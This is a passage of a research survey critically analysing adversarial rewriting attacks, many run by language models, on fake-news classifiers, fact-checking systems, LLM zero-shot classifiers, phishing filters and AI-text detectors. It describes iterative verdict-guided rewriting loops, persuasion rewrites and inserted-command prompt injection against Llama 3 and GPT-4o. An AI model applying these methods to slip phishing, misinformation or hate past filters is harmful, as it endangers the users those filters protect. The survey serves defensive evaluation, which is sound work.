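TREPAT makes some obvious errors, such as changing "an american 1986 film" to "an american 1986 american movie" and producing "belief beliefs" in a news article. Przybyła and colleagues attribute these errors to language models' tendency to invent things. TREPAT's third stage may also be partly responsible. If the language model moves "american" to a later position, the program treats this as a deletion in one place and a longer phrase in another. It discards edits that only delete text, so the word can appear twice.

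A more serious failure involves the claim that the American football player Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers. The evidence said that the 49ers had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT's version of the evidence repeated that he was selected in the draft but left out the team. The paper presents this as an example of repetition, but the omission matters more because the evidence no longer mentions the team in the claim. BERT-Attack kept the evidence and changed the team's name in the claim to "special francisco 49ers".

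Other edits keep the facts but sound odd. In a sentence about Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, TREPAT changed "eight legs" to "eight hooves!", whereas BERT-Attack changed the number of legs to six.

### Softened wording

Przybyła and colleagues also noticed that language models often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which stand out because such wording is common in discussions around misinformation. TREPAT's filters removed most of the euphemisms for changing too much of the text, so the main effect of softening was to leave the attack with fewer usable candidates. An attack that used the paraphrases without such filters would have kept the euphemisms.

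A model can soften text even when asked only to paraphrase it. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences collected by searching for slurs and other slang. Linguists rated a sample of 1,250 originals and their paraphrases on a scale from 1 (formal or polite) to 4 (taboo), without knowing which were which. Sentences originally rated taboo fell by an average of 1.7 levels, and derogatory ones by 0.9. Part of the drop for taboo sentences was unavoidable because they started at the top of the scale, but derogatory sentences could have moved up as well as down. The model refused only 232 of 70,041 attempts.

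In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a slightly different request, asking it to polish messages while keeping their meaning. It removed the profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any. It declined to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxic comment collection, nearly all of them among the most hostile.

To measure how much hostility survived, Chen and Chen trained a classifier to predict how toxic people had found the original messages. After Llama polished the messages, the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the human ratings fell to 42% of its original value. Translating the messages into German and back kept at least 89% of each of the six signals they measured, including toxicity, politeness and irony. Back-translation also changed fewer words than Llama did (21% against 36%), but the difference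 in signal kept suggests that the loss comes more from the style Llama imposes than from rewording itself.

The effect seems to be much weaker on ordinary text. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, Llama 3.1 also moved the tone towards neutral, but the average sentiment score fell only from 13.2% to 11.4%.

Whether softening the text invalidates an attack depends on what the label means. For a toxicity filter, a polite version of an insult may no longer be toxic, and the filter is right to let it through. Chen and Chen found that retraining their classifier on polished messages recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, so most of the hostility seems to have gone from the text. Propaganda labels have a similar problem because they depend on techniques such as name-calling. Replacing the insult with a neutral description may remove the propaganda too. However,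 a false claim about a vaccine is still false when it is worded politely.

### Scores that platforms do not show

TREPAT's search relies on numerical scores that a social media platform would not normally reveal. In the food-prices example, the scores 0.70, 0.60 and 0.79 showed which edit to build on. A user who posted the same three variants would see only that the platform had rejected all three. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) criticises many earlier attacks for assuming access to scores and for ignoring query limits. TREPAT accounts for query limits but still assumes access to scores. A later section covers attacks that use only the classifier's verdict.

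Przybyła and colleagues say they kept the reliance on scores deliberately. A platform can test its own classifier with TREPAT because it has the scores, but an outside attacker can't use TREPAT directly. This protection is incomplete, since an attacker could run TREPAT against a substitute classifier and post the results. The experiments didn't test how many of TREPAT's adversarial examples would also fool a second classifier.

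## Fact-checking systems and language models used as classifiers

The classifiers in the previous sections learned their task from labelled examples, and any evidence they used was supplied with the claim. Two other kinds of system now do similar work. A fact-checking system searches for evidence itself and compares the claim with what it finds. A language model prompted as a zero-shot classifier receives a text and a question, such as whether the text is spam, and answers without training on the task. Both often return only a verdict, but TREPAT needs scores, so an attacker can't use it on them directly.

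### Two stages that can fail

Fact-checking systems have a retrieval stage, which finds relevant passages, and a comparison stage, which decides whether the passages support the claim. Older systems search a fixed collection, often by matching words. In newer ones, a language model writes web searches and reads the results.

Suppose someone claims that a bridge opened in 1950, when it actually opened in 1937. If a rewrite describes the bridge without naming it, the search may return pages about other bridges, so the comparison stage never receives the right date. If the rewrite keeps the name but makes the date hard to pick out in a long sentence, the search may succeed and the comparison fail. A calmer tone might fool a fake-news classifier, but it doesn't change the date on a page that says the bridge opened in 1937.

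An attacker could also tamper with the evidence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists 13 attacks of that kind, but unlike rewording the claim, they require control over the sources.

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested the two stages separately. For the comparison stage, they gave trained classifiers true and false claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, with or without the correct evidence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B reworded each claim neutrally and with 15 persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to popularity.

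| Accuracy on FEVER | RoBERTa, claim only | RoBERTa, with evidence | Llama 3 8B, claim only | Llama 3 8B, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 81.4% | 94.3% | 82.8% | 90.3% |
| Neutral paraphrases | 75.7% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Persuasive rewrites (average) | 68.2% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 76.1% |

Neutral paraphrasing lowered scores by only three to six points. Persuasive rewriting lowered them much more, but when evidence was available, most of the errors it caused were on true claims. Without evidence, RoBERTa accepted 31% of the persuasively reworded false claims that it had originally rejected. With evidence, it accepted only 7% of them, but it rejected 39% of the true claims that it had originally accepted, compared with 22% without evidence. When evidence is available, the attack is therefore more useful for discrediting true claims than for spreading false ones.

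For the retrieval stage, Leite and colleagues measured the share of correct Wikipedia pages that appeared in the top five results. Persuasive rewriting lowered this share by 17 percentage points for a word-matching search and by 8 for a search that compares meanings. Averaged over FEVER and a second dataset, vague wording, such as "holiday season" for "Thanksgiving", lowered it by 54 and 44 points, respectively, and got 27% of false claims past RoBERTa even when it was given the right evidence. Repeating parts of the claim got 17% past RoBERTa but hardly affected the search.

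Llama 3 8B was also used as a second rewriter on the other dataset, with almost the same results as Qwen. RoBERTa's accuracy when given evidence fell from 89.4% to 72.7% on Llama's rewrites and to 72.6% on Qwen's.

An attacker who could see RoBERTa's probabilities and choose the most damaging of the 15 persuasive versions reduced its accuracy with evidence to 16%. That figure probably exaggerates the danger. When people checked a sample of the rewrites, 90% had kept their label, and most of the others had become impossible to verify. If each version independently had a 90% chance of keeping its label, all 15 would keep it for only about one claim in five, so the attacker could often choose a version that had not.

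### Ten attempts with a verdict after each

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked complete fact-checking systems using nothing but their true-or-false verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o did all the rewriting. There were four targets:

- **Verifact** searches Google and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge the claim.
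- **ICL** also searches Google, but uses a 72B Qwen2 model.
- **Perplexity** is a commercial service that searches the web in real time.
- **ClaimBuster** is an older system that looks for matching words in a fixed collection.

The claims were 500 political statements that PolitiFact had checked. Each attack ran for up to ten rounds, with one query per round:

1. One copy of GPT-4o, the attacker, rewrites the claim.
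2. Two similarity measures, one of them BERTScore, compare the rewrite with the original. GPT-4o judges whether the central assertion is unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the text is coherent.
3. The target returns its verdict.
4. If the rewrite passes every check and the verdict is wrong, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, a second copy of GPT-4o reviews the attempts so far and revises the attacker's instructions.

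| Attack success rate | Verifact | ICL | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four word- and character-level attacks | 2.18% | 3.90% | 1.16% | 26.56% |
| GPT-4o with fixed instructions | 35.92% | 20.11% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| GPT-4o with revised instructions | 40.34% | 30.35% | 19.95% | 97.02% |

The attack cost 30 to 50 US cents per claim and usually took less than 90 seconds.

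ClaimBuster's 97% needs qualification because the system often answered that it had too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as wrong. Failing to find evidence for a reworded claim is a weakness, but it is different from declaring a false claim true, because a platform could send the unresolved claim to a human reviewer.

The success rates also combine false claims that passed as true with true claims that passed as false. About 85% of the statements in the full dataset are false, so a system that always answered "false" would be nearly as accurate as Perplexity, which scored 86.2%. If the 500 statements had the same mix, Perplexity's published scores imply that it recognised about 95% of the false ones but only 38% of the true ones. On that assumption, the attack made Perplexity accept between 14% and 21% of the false claims it had correctly rejected, depending on how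 many of the successes involved true claims.

### How much the feedback added

The version with fixed instructions used a single agent and had ten attempts, like the full attack, so the difference between the last two rows of the table is the gain from revising the instructions. This gain was 4 percentage points on Verifact, 10 on ICL and 5 on Perplexity. The single agent achieved between two thirds and nine tenths of the full attack's success on these systems. Giving the second agent only the latest attempt produced results between those of the single agent and the full attack.

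Bethany and colleagues conclude that revision helps most against the most robust targets. The evidence is mixed, because Perplexity was more robust than ICL, but revision helped only half as much against it. They ran each attack once, and the margin of error for each success rate is about four or five points. The gain on Verifact could therefore be due to chance, but the gain on ICL is large enough that chance is a harder explanation to accept.

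Even the single agent relied on the target's verdicts, so its success rate of 14.55% to 35.92% is not comparable to the 35% of lies that got past the lie detector after one unguided paraphrase by Llama 3.3. Bethany and colleagues do not report a success rate for the first attempt alone, though the full attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success within four attempts.

### An uneven comparison with older attacks

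The word- and character-level attacks, which included TextFooler, were at a serious disadvantage because they need scores, which the fact-checking systems don't provide. The researchers instead ran them against a RoBERTa model trained on an older collection of PolitiFact statements, then tested the results on the fact-checking systems. RoBERTa retrieves no evidence, so words that affect its score may not affect a system that searches the web.

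Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) call this "not an entirely fair comparison" in *CAMOUFLAGE*, an earlier version of the paper. The 2026 version attributes most of the gap to rewriting whole sentences, citing the single agent's results. But the single agent also had direct access to the target, so its results can't show how much each advantage contributed. A fairer test would have run GPT-4o against the same substitute. It could also have included some of the word-level attacks that need only verdicts, several of which the paper cites but doesn't test.

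Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *DECEIVE-AFC*. They had GPT-4o refine its rewrites against a substitute system, then tried the rewrites on three other systems that search the web. Between 18.8% and 31.4% succeeded, compared with 4.3% to 12.1% for four character-level attacks. Whole-sentence rewriting can therefore work without direct access to the target. However, the substitute was also a language model with web search, which made it much closer to the targets than RoBERTa was.

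### Whether the false claims stayed false

The successful rewrites in Bethany and colleagues' experiment were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and contained more hedges such as "might" and "reportedly". Adding a hedge can change a claim's correct label, since "The senator reportedly took a bribe" can be true even if the senator did not take one.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *AtomEval* how far such changes can inflate success rates. They had GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five styles, without feedback. Their program broke each claim into a subject, a relation, an object and conditions such as dates, and checked whether the rewrite still implied the original claim. In the worst case, Mistral's rewrites changed the verdict on 294 of 375 claims (78.4%), but only one of them preserved the original false claim (0.27%). This is an extreme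 example because Mistral had been told to weaken or remove details.

Even in the style closest to ordinary paraphrasing, GPT-4.1's rewrites changed a Gemma classifier's verdict on 17.1% of claims, but only 2.4% of claims were valid successes. A similarity filter reduced the 17.1% to just 16.8%. Against BERT, however, most of GPT-4.1's successes were valid (10.3% out of 12.7%). The validity figures are approximate because the program that judged validity agreed with humans 87.5% of the time.

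Bethany and colleagues used stricter checks than a similarity filter. GPT-4o had to confirm that the central assertion was unchanged, and the researchers set their similarity thresholds using human judgements of 200 pairs. No pair that the annotators rejected passed all the checks, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds to achieve this on those same pairs, and nobody checked the final successful attacks by hand. Cen and colleagues found that when rewrites were judged directly, without breaking the claim into parts, about 40% of those accepted were invalid. The 20% to 40% success rates on modern systems are therefore best read as upper estimates.

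### Simplifying claims before checking them

The successful rewrites were hard to read, so Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify each one before it reached the fact-checking system. The attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL, from 40.3% to 20.8% on Verifact, from 20.0% to 10.4% on Perplexity and from 97.0% to 58.3% on ClaimBuster. The headline reduction of 65.18% is the relative drop on ICL, where the absolute drop was about 20 percentage points.

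They don't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims. Accuracy could well fall, because they instructed GPT-4o to remove ambiguous qualifiers. "This drug may cause headaches" could become a different claim, "This drug causes headaches".

The test also favoured the defence in two ways. First, the attacker didn't know about the defence and couldn't use its ten attempts to get around it. Second, the researchers applied the defence only to rewrites that had already succeeded. Systems built on language models and live searches can give different answers to the same question, so some of those rewrites might have failed on a second try anyway. Resubmitting them without simplification would have shown how many did.

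### Language models as attackers and targets

*Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2024) was an early test of whether a language model can attack a classifier by trial and error. Three open-weight models, none of them Llama, altered 643 hateful tweets to evade a conventional BERT hate speech classifier, and received its score after each change. Mistral 7B succeeded on 75% of the tweets, Mixtral on 91% and OpenChat 3.5 on 97%. The models were told to make small changes to characters, such as replacing a letter with a similar-looking digit, so the attacks were mostly not paraphrases. However, OpenChat sometimes rewrote whole sentences and occasionally reversed their meaning.

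In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o both as attackers and as zero-shot classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. In the main attack, the attacking model explains why the target might have chosen its verdict, writes instructions that address those reasons, and follows them to produce a rewrite. It then scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack repeats these steps for up to eight rounds, with the target's verdict as the only outside feedback.

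| Attack success rate | Llama 3 attacks Llama 3 | GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o | GPT-4o attacks Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| Second spam collection | 61.3% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| False political statements | 100.0% | 65.5% | 60.9% |

When GPT-4o was the attacker, the choice of target model mostly made little difference, except on toxic comments, where Llama 3 was harder to fool. Against the same Llama 3 target, Llama 3 had higher success rates than GPT-4o on every task, but this doesn't show that it was the better rewriter. Each attacker scored the similarity of its own rewrites, and Llama 3 had a lower pass mark (6 instead of 7). Llama 3 also gave high similarity scores to some rewrites that contained only fragments of the original, particularly in a simpler version of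 the attack without the explanations.

An older, less targeted method that uses typos, synonyms and blind paraphrasing never succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. This may be because a zero-shot classifier hasn't learned the quirks of a particular training set, so it relies on fewer patterns that a paraphrase could disrupt.

Unlike conventional classifiers, prompted models can wrongly treat part of the text as an instruction. Inserted commands succeeded against Llama 3 in 38% to 100% of cases, depending on the task, but against GPT-4o in less than 6%. Inserting commands is not a paraphrase attack, and the commands were easy to spot. Another language-model check caught all of them without false alarms.

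### Polite versions of hateful texts

The success rates of 93% to 99% for hate speech are mostly not evidence of weak classifiers, because the attacker's instructions explicitly asked the model to remove the offensive language. In one of Sultana and colleagues' examples, a tweet that insulted a woman and rated her out of ten became a tweet that rated "this person". As with the softened insults in the previous section, the new classification may be correct. The researchers acknowledge that many rewrites were less aggressive than the originals, but they don't estimate how many kept their true label.

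The political statements have a similar problem. One false statement held a congressman responsible for a federal loan guarantee, and the rewrite said only that he had supported it. In the spam tests, the rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer could put the real ones back, but the classifier might then recognise the message as spam again.

This also affects how to interpret the transfer tests, in which Sultana and colleagues tried rewrites that had fooled one model on classifiers that had played no part in the attack. Between 68% and 100% of these rewrites succeeded again. The spam results suggest that different classifiers share weaknesses. For hate speech, where the figure was 100%, the classifiers may have correctly labelled polite sentences as not hateful.

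Three defences did little against the main attack. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unaltered texts missed 91% to 100% of the rewrites, which read like normal prose. A language model asked to spot manipulated text missed at least 95% of them and wrongly flagged 6% to 31% of unaltered texts. Paraphrasing the rewrites again before classifying them restored the original verdict for 16% to 25% of the spam but at most 10% of the other texts, and it can't bring back an insult that the attack has already removed from a tweet.

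## Phishing filters and reworded emails

The sender of a phishing email poses as a bank, an employer or another trusted party to get the reader to hand over a password, money or other valuable information. The email's true label depends on what it requests and who really sent it, so an impostor who asks politely for a password is phishing as much as one who makes threats. Phishing filters also have more evidence to use than most of the classifiers in earlier sections, because an email comes with a sender's address, technical headers and often links or attachments. Rewording the text doesn't change any of these.

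### GPT-4o against eleven filters

*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an early test that included commercial products, compared how well filters caught phishing emails before and after rewording. The emails came from two public collections. The Nazario sample had 600 phishing emails with deceptive requests and fake links, and 600 legitimate emails. The Nigerian Fraud sample had 400 phishing emails, mostly financial scams, and 400 legitimate ones.

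Three of the eleven filters were established products: Gmail's spam filter, Proofpoint, and the open-source SpamAssassin. Another three were word-count classifiers that the researchers trained on other emails from the same collections. The last five were language models, including Llama 3, which classified each email three times and used the majority label.

GPT-4o did all the rewording in these tests, so they measure Llama 3 only as a detector. GPT-4o rewrote the subject and body of each phishing email twice, once from instructions alone and once with three examples. The paraphrases were unguided, although the instructions included the aim of getting past filters.

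| Phishing emails caught | Nazario, original | Nazario, reworded | Nazario, reworded with examples | Nigerian Fraud, original | Nigerian Fraud, reworded | Nigerian Fraud, reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 99.0% | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 85.0% |
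| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Support vector machine | 92.5% | 88.8% | 70.2% | 97.5% | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 83.8% | 81.8% |

These percentages come from the paper's counts and differ slightly from its printed recall figures, which seem to mix up the two classes. For example, Gmail's lowest printed recall is 83.0%, but Gmail missed 117 of 600 phishing emails, so its recall was 80.5%.

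Gmail had missed only 11 of the same 600 emails in their original form. The attack's success rate against Gmail was between 18% and 20%, depending on whether the 117 reworded emails it missed include the original 11. For Naive Bayes, the same calculation gives 26% to 32%. Giving GPT-4o examples helped the attack a lot on Nazario but not much on Nigerian Fraud, where Proofpoint caught three more emails written with examples than without.

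| Phishing emails caught (Nigerian Fraud) | Original | Reworded | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 93.0% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3 | 99.0% | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97.5% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.0% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 96.5% | 81.0% | 77.8% |

Llama 3 was the best detector of reworded emails in this table, and it wrongly flagged only 8 of the 400 legitimate emails. On the emails written with examples, the language models lost 11 percentage points on average, about the same as the three established products, while the word-count classifiers lost 16. The losses were larger in a second set of results for the language models, which is labelled Nazario in the paper's text but Nigerian Fraud in the table caption. In that set, Llama 3 fell from 99.3% to 86.5% and Gemini from 97.3% to 69.0%.

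### What a word-count classifier loses

A Naive Bayes classifier learns how often each word occurs in phishing and in legitimate emails. Afane and colleagues explain its sensitivity to single words with Bayes' rule:

P(phishing | w) = P(w | phishing) × P(phishing) / P(w)

Here P(w | phishing) is the share of phishing emails that contain the word w, P(phishing) is the share of all emails that are phishing, and P(w) is the share of all emails that contain w. As an invented example, suppose half of the training emails are phishing, and a word occurs in 20% of the phishing emails and 1% of the legitimate ones. Then P(w) is 0.105, and an email with that word has a probability of 0.20 × 0.5 / 0.105 = 0.95 of being phishing. If the word instead occurred in 6% of the phishing emails and 5% of the legitimate ones, the probability would be only 0.55.

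The classifier scores an email by multiplying the ratios P(w | phishing) / P(w | legitimate) of its words, which treats the words as independent (the "naive" assumption). Two words with a ratio of 20 each give odds of 400 to 1 in favour of phishing. If a paraphrase replaces them with words whose ratios are 1.2 and 0.5, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1, a probability of 0.375, and the email passes, even though the request can be exactly the same. A word that never occurred in the training emails has almost no effect on the odds.

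Logistic regression has the same weakness. It adds up a learned weight for each word to get a total, s, and calculates the probability of phishing as 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b)), where b is a constant. When a paraphrase removes every word with a large weight, s is close to zero and the classification depends mainly on b. If b is −1, the probability is about 0.27.

In a sample of 200 emails, Afane and colleagues found that a few highly suspicious words mostly determined how the classifiers scored the originals. The reworded emails used vocabulary that is more common in ordinary business mail, but some telltale words, such as "login", remained. Such words are hard to avoid in an email that asks for a password, which may be why Naive Bayes still caught about 70% of the emails in its worst test. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails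 written from scratch by language models were also closer to legitimate emails in wording and content than older phishing emails were.

The loss of familiar words can't fully explain the results, because the language models, which have no fixed word list, also missed more phishing emails after rewording. They may have relied on tone. In a published illustration with five emails, Llama 3 labeled two reworded phishing emails as legitimate and gave their calm tone as one reason in both cases.

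Another possible explanation is that some detectors had been trained on the original emails, which come from well-known public collections. Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025), in *Constructing and Benchmarking*, found that Qwen2.5 72B was noticeably less accurate on new emails from 2026 than on emails from public datasets, and suspected that its training data had included the public ones. If the same is true of the models that Afane and colleagues tested, part of the drop comes from losing an unfair advantage on the originals. Testing new phishing emails before and after rewording would avoid this problem.

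### Whether the request survives

A filter is right to let a rewritten email through if it no longer asks the victim for anything harmful. Afane and colleagues told GPT-4o to request the same information as the original email but leave out certain kinds of content, which could remove part of the offer in a scam that promises money. They don't report checking how many rewrites would still have worked as phishing, so their figures are upper limits on the attack's true success rate.

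In their survey *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) rewrote 1,600 phishing messages by three methods. One method, which follows Afane and colleagues, lets a language model reword the messages fairly freely. Among the messages reworded this way, explicit requests to log in or submit information were 32 to 39 percentage points less common in those that two of the best detectors missed than in those they caught. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the rewrites made the same request less openly. But some of the missed messages may have lost the request altogether, and a person would have to read them to determine how many.

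A valid phishing email is useful to a criminal only if someone responds to it. Heiding et al. (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, found that 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that a language model had written without human help. The share was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for a control group of emails. But the model wrote its emails from scratch, and a rewrite designed to get past a filter might persuade fewer people. None of the rewording experiments measured clicks.

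### Headers, links and attachments

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested how much the rest of an email helps a filter when the body has been reworded. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword the bodies of old spam emails but preserve all links, then classified the results with SpamAssassin. They tested one version with the original technical headers, apart from anonymised addresses and a new date, and another with only a few basic headers.

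| SpamAssassin's results | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered spam caught | 1,457 of 2,361 (61.7%) | 189 of 2,091 (9.0%) |
| Previously caught spam missed after GPT-3.5 reworded it | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |
| Previously caught spam missed after word replacement from a list | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |

When the headers were intact, the filter still caught more than 90% of the reworded emails. It evidently got much of its evidence from the headers, since it missed 91% of the unaltered spam without them. The few emails it caught without headers must have had especially suspicious text, and rewording got nearly three quarters of these past it. The attack's success rates with and without headers therefore describe different sets of emails, and the gap between them is only a rough measure of what headers contribute.

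Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the spam got through after the whole procedure. This figure is misleading as a measure of the attack, because 1,902 of these 2,003 emails had already passed without rewording. The emails were also nearly 20 years old, and SpamAssassin ran with its default settings. GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth of the requests, so the most blatant emails may be missing from the results. When the researchers sent the same requests to GPT-4o, it blocked nearly 95%.

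Language models also detect phishing better when they have more than an email's text. Tóth and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B with only the subject and body, and with the links, sender's domain and attachments added. The additional information raised F1 for phishing from 0.939 to 0.958 for Gemini and from 0.893 to 0.917 for Qwen, but both models then mistook more of the ordinary spam for legitimate email.

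A model can identify evidence of phishing and still give it too little weight. In the illustration, Llama 3 classified two phishing emails as legitimate, even though its answer for one of them mentioned that the sender's address did not look official.

Paraphrasing the text of a phishing email also doesn't hide a suspicious attachment. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) found that 371,662 of 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 had at least one attachment, most often an image or a PDF.

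Afane and colleagues' results for Gmail and Proofpoint are hard to interpret because these filters normally consider the sender's reputation, and the researchers themselves sent the emails to the test accounts. A criminal's server might have a worse reputation than the researchers' server, and the filters might then catch more of the reworded emails.

### Training on reworded emails

Afane and colleagues used Llama 3 as a rewriter in the second part of their study. They built two versions of a 5,000-email training set called LLM-Nazario by adding reworded and newly generated phishing emails to the originals. GPT-4 wrote the additions for one version and Llama 3 wrote them for the other. They trained the three word-count classifiers on each version, and on the traditional emails alone for comparison, and tested them only on reworded phishing emails.

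Accuracy rose by an average of 10.9% for logistic regression and 10.4% for Naive Bayes. The support vector machine improved most, by 12.9%, and reached 94.4%. If these gains are in percentage points, as seems likely, its accuracy started at about 81.5%.

The paper doesn't name the model that reworded the test emails. If it was GPT-4 or Llama 3, a classifier may have learned phrases that model often uses, and could be much less accurate on emails from a third model. Testing on emails from a model not used to make the training set would show whether accuracy drops. A later section covers training on paraphrases as a general defence.

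The test also contained no legitimate emails, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A classifier that flagged every machine-written email would have scored 100%, and Su, Cardie and Nakov found that fake-news classifiers readily learn this kind of shortcut. The description of LLM-Nazario mentions reworded phishing emails but no reworded legitimate ones. A phishing filter might therefore send an office worker's email to spam because a language model tidied it up.

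An attack that fools one detector may not fool others, judging by Chen and colleagues' tests of ten existing detectors. They gave different models the same instructions for writing phishing emails. SecureNet, the best of the ten on human-written phishing, caught just 7.4% of the emails from a DeepSeek model, while XGBoost, a simpler detector, caught 87.8%.

They also scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well verdicts match true labels. It is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. SecureNet scored 0.64 on emails from a Llama model but only 0.19 on emails from a Claude model, while SpamAssassin scored higher on Claude's emails (0.36) than on Llama's (0.10). So it makes little sense to call one language model's phishing harder to detect than another's without naming the detector.

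Scores also depended on the rewriting method. ScamLLM, another detector, scored 0.57 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms and 0.01 when the model could reword freely. SpamAssassin's score again moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.23 to 0.42. All the rewrites started from the same 1,600 messages, so differences between the original emails can't explain these results.

### Small local models

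An organisation that wants to keep its email private could run a language model on its own computers as a phishing filter. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters and none of them Llama, with conventional classifiers. The language models were 49% to 81% accurate, even after excluding answers with no usable verdict. Four word-count classifiers reached 95% to 98%, and small neural networks nearly 99%. The comparison favours the conventional classifiers because they had trained on emails from the same dataset, while the language models had no training on the task.

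Thapa and colleagues measured these accuracies on emails that nobody had reworded, although their abstract says that reworded emails can significantly degrade both kinds of detector. For rewording, they cite Afane and colleagues, and the losses they list for emails written with examples (6.5 points for Naive Bayes and 8.25 for logistic regression, for instance) match the earlier paper's Nigerian Fraud results exactly. It is therefore still unknown whether small local models resist rewording better than word-count classifiers.

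Liu and Stirewalt used a language model on their own computer to reword phishing emails for a Washington State University poster, *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*. A classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, caught 99.7% of the originals and 88.0% of the rewrites. They don't name the rewriting model, so it may or may not have been a Llama. None of these studies gives a separate detection rate for emails reworded by Llama 3.

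### Newer models and the cost of false alarms

In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 as filters. They used GPT-4o and methods from the TextAttack toolkit to reword 200 phishing emails that all three models had classified correctly. The rewrites used professional language but kept the same meaning and requests. Removing refusals and corrupted texts left 189 rewrites.

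| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded phishing emails missed | 4.2% (8 of 189) | 12.7% (24 of 189) | 0% (0 of 189) |
| Legitimate English emails wrongly flagged, in a separate test | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |

Grok-3 flags a quarter of all legitimate emails (second row). Its bar for calling something phishing is so low that a paraphrase has to change its assessment a great deal to get through, which makes it look immune to rewording. Claude missed the most rewrites but raised by far the fewest false alarms. The experiment can't separate a model's understanding of phishing from its general readiness to flag emails, because it didn't compare the models at the same false alarm rate.

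False alarms also account for most of the accuracy drop reported in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026). Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained a word-count classifier and DistilBERT on public email collections. Both were about 99% accurate on ordinary test emails but only 64% accurate on 275 emails that older attacks such as TextFooler had altered. They still caught 87% and 91% of the phishing emails in that set, but they also flagged 70% and 76% of the legitimate ones. The change of source may have caused many of these errors, because the altered emails came from a different source than the training data and the researchers did not test the classifiers on the same emails before alteration.

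Ahmed and Pourmoafi give the example of an organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1,000 are phishing. At Hasan and colleagues' rates, Grok-3 would wrongly flag about 11,800 legitimate emails a day, GPT-4o 4,900 and Claude about 1,200. If each model caught every phishing email in its original wording, and criminals then reworded them all, Claude would miss about 127 a day, GPT-4o 42 and Grok-3 close to none.

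## AI-text detectors: when a Llama 3 paraphrase makes detection easier

Schools use AI-text detectors on essays, and some employers use them in hiring. An attacker usually starts with a machine-written text and tries to make it pass as human-written.

Paraphrasing attacks on AI-text detectors are easier to score than attacks on a phishing filter or a fact-checking system. A machine paraphrase of machine-written text is still machine-written, so every paraphrase that the detector classifies as human is a valid adversarial example.

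An unguided paraphrase by Llama 3 is a poor attack on most of these detectors. In the main experiment, it even raised the AUC of several of them, meaning they ranked machine-written texts above human ones more reliably. Llama 3 was a far more effective attack when a detector guided its choice of words.

### Three kinds of detector

A trained detector is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine text. OpenAI released two in 2019, a base and a large version of RoBERTa trained to recognise text generated by its GPT-2 model. The MAGE detector was trained on a much more varied dataset, also called MAGE. RADAR was trained against a paraphraser, a method covered in the next section.

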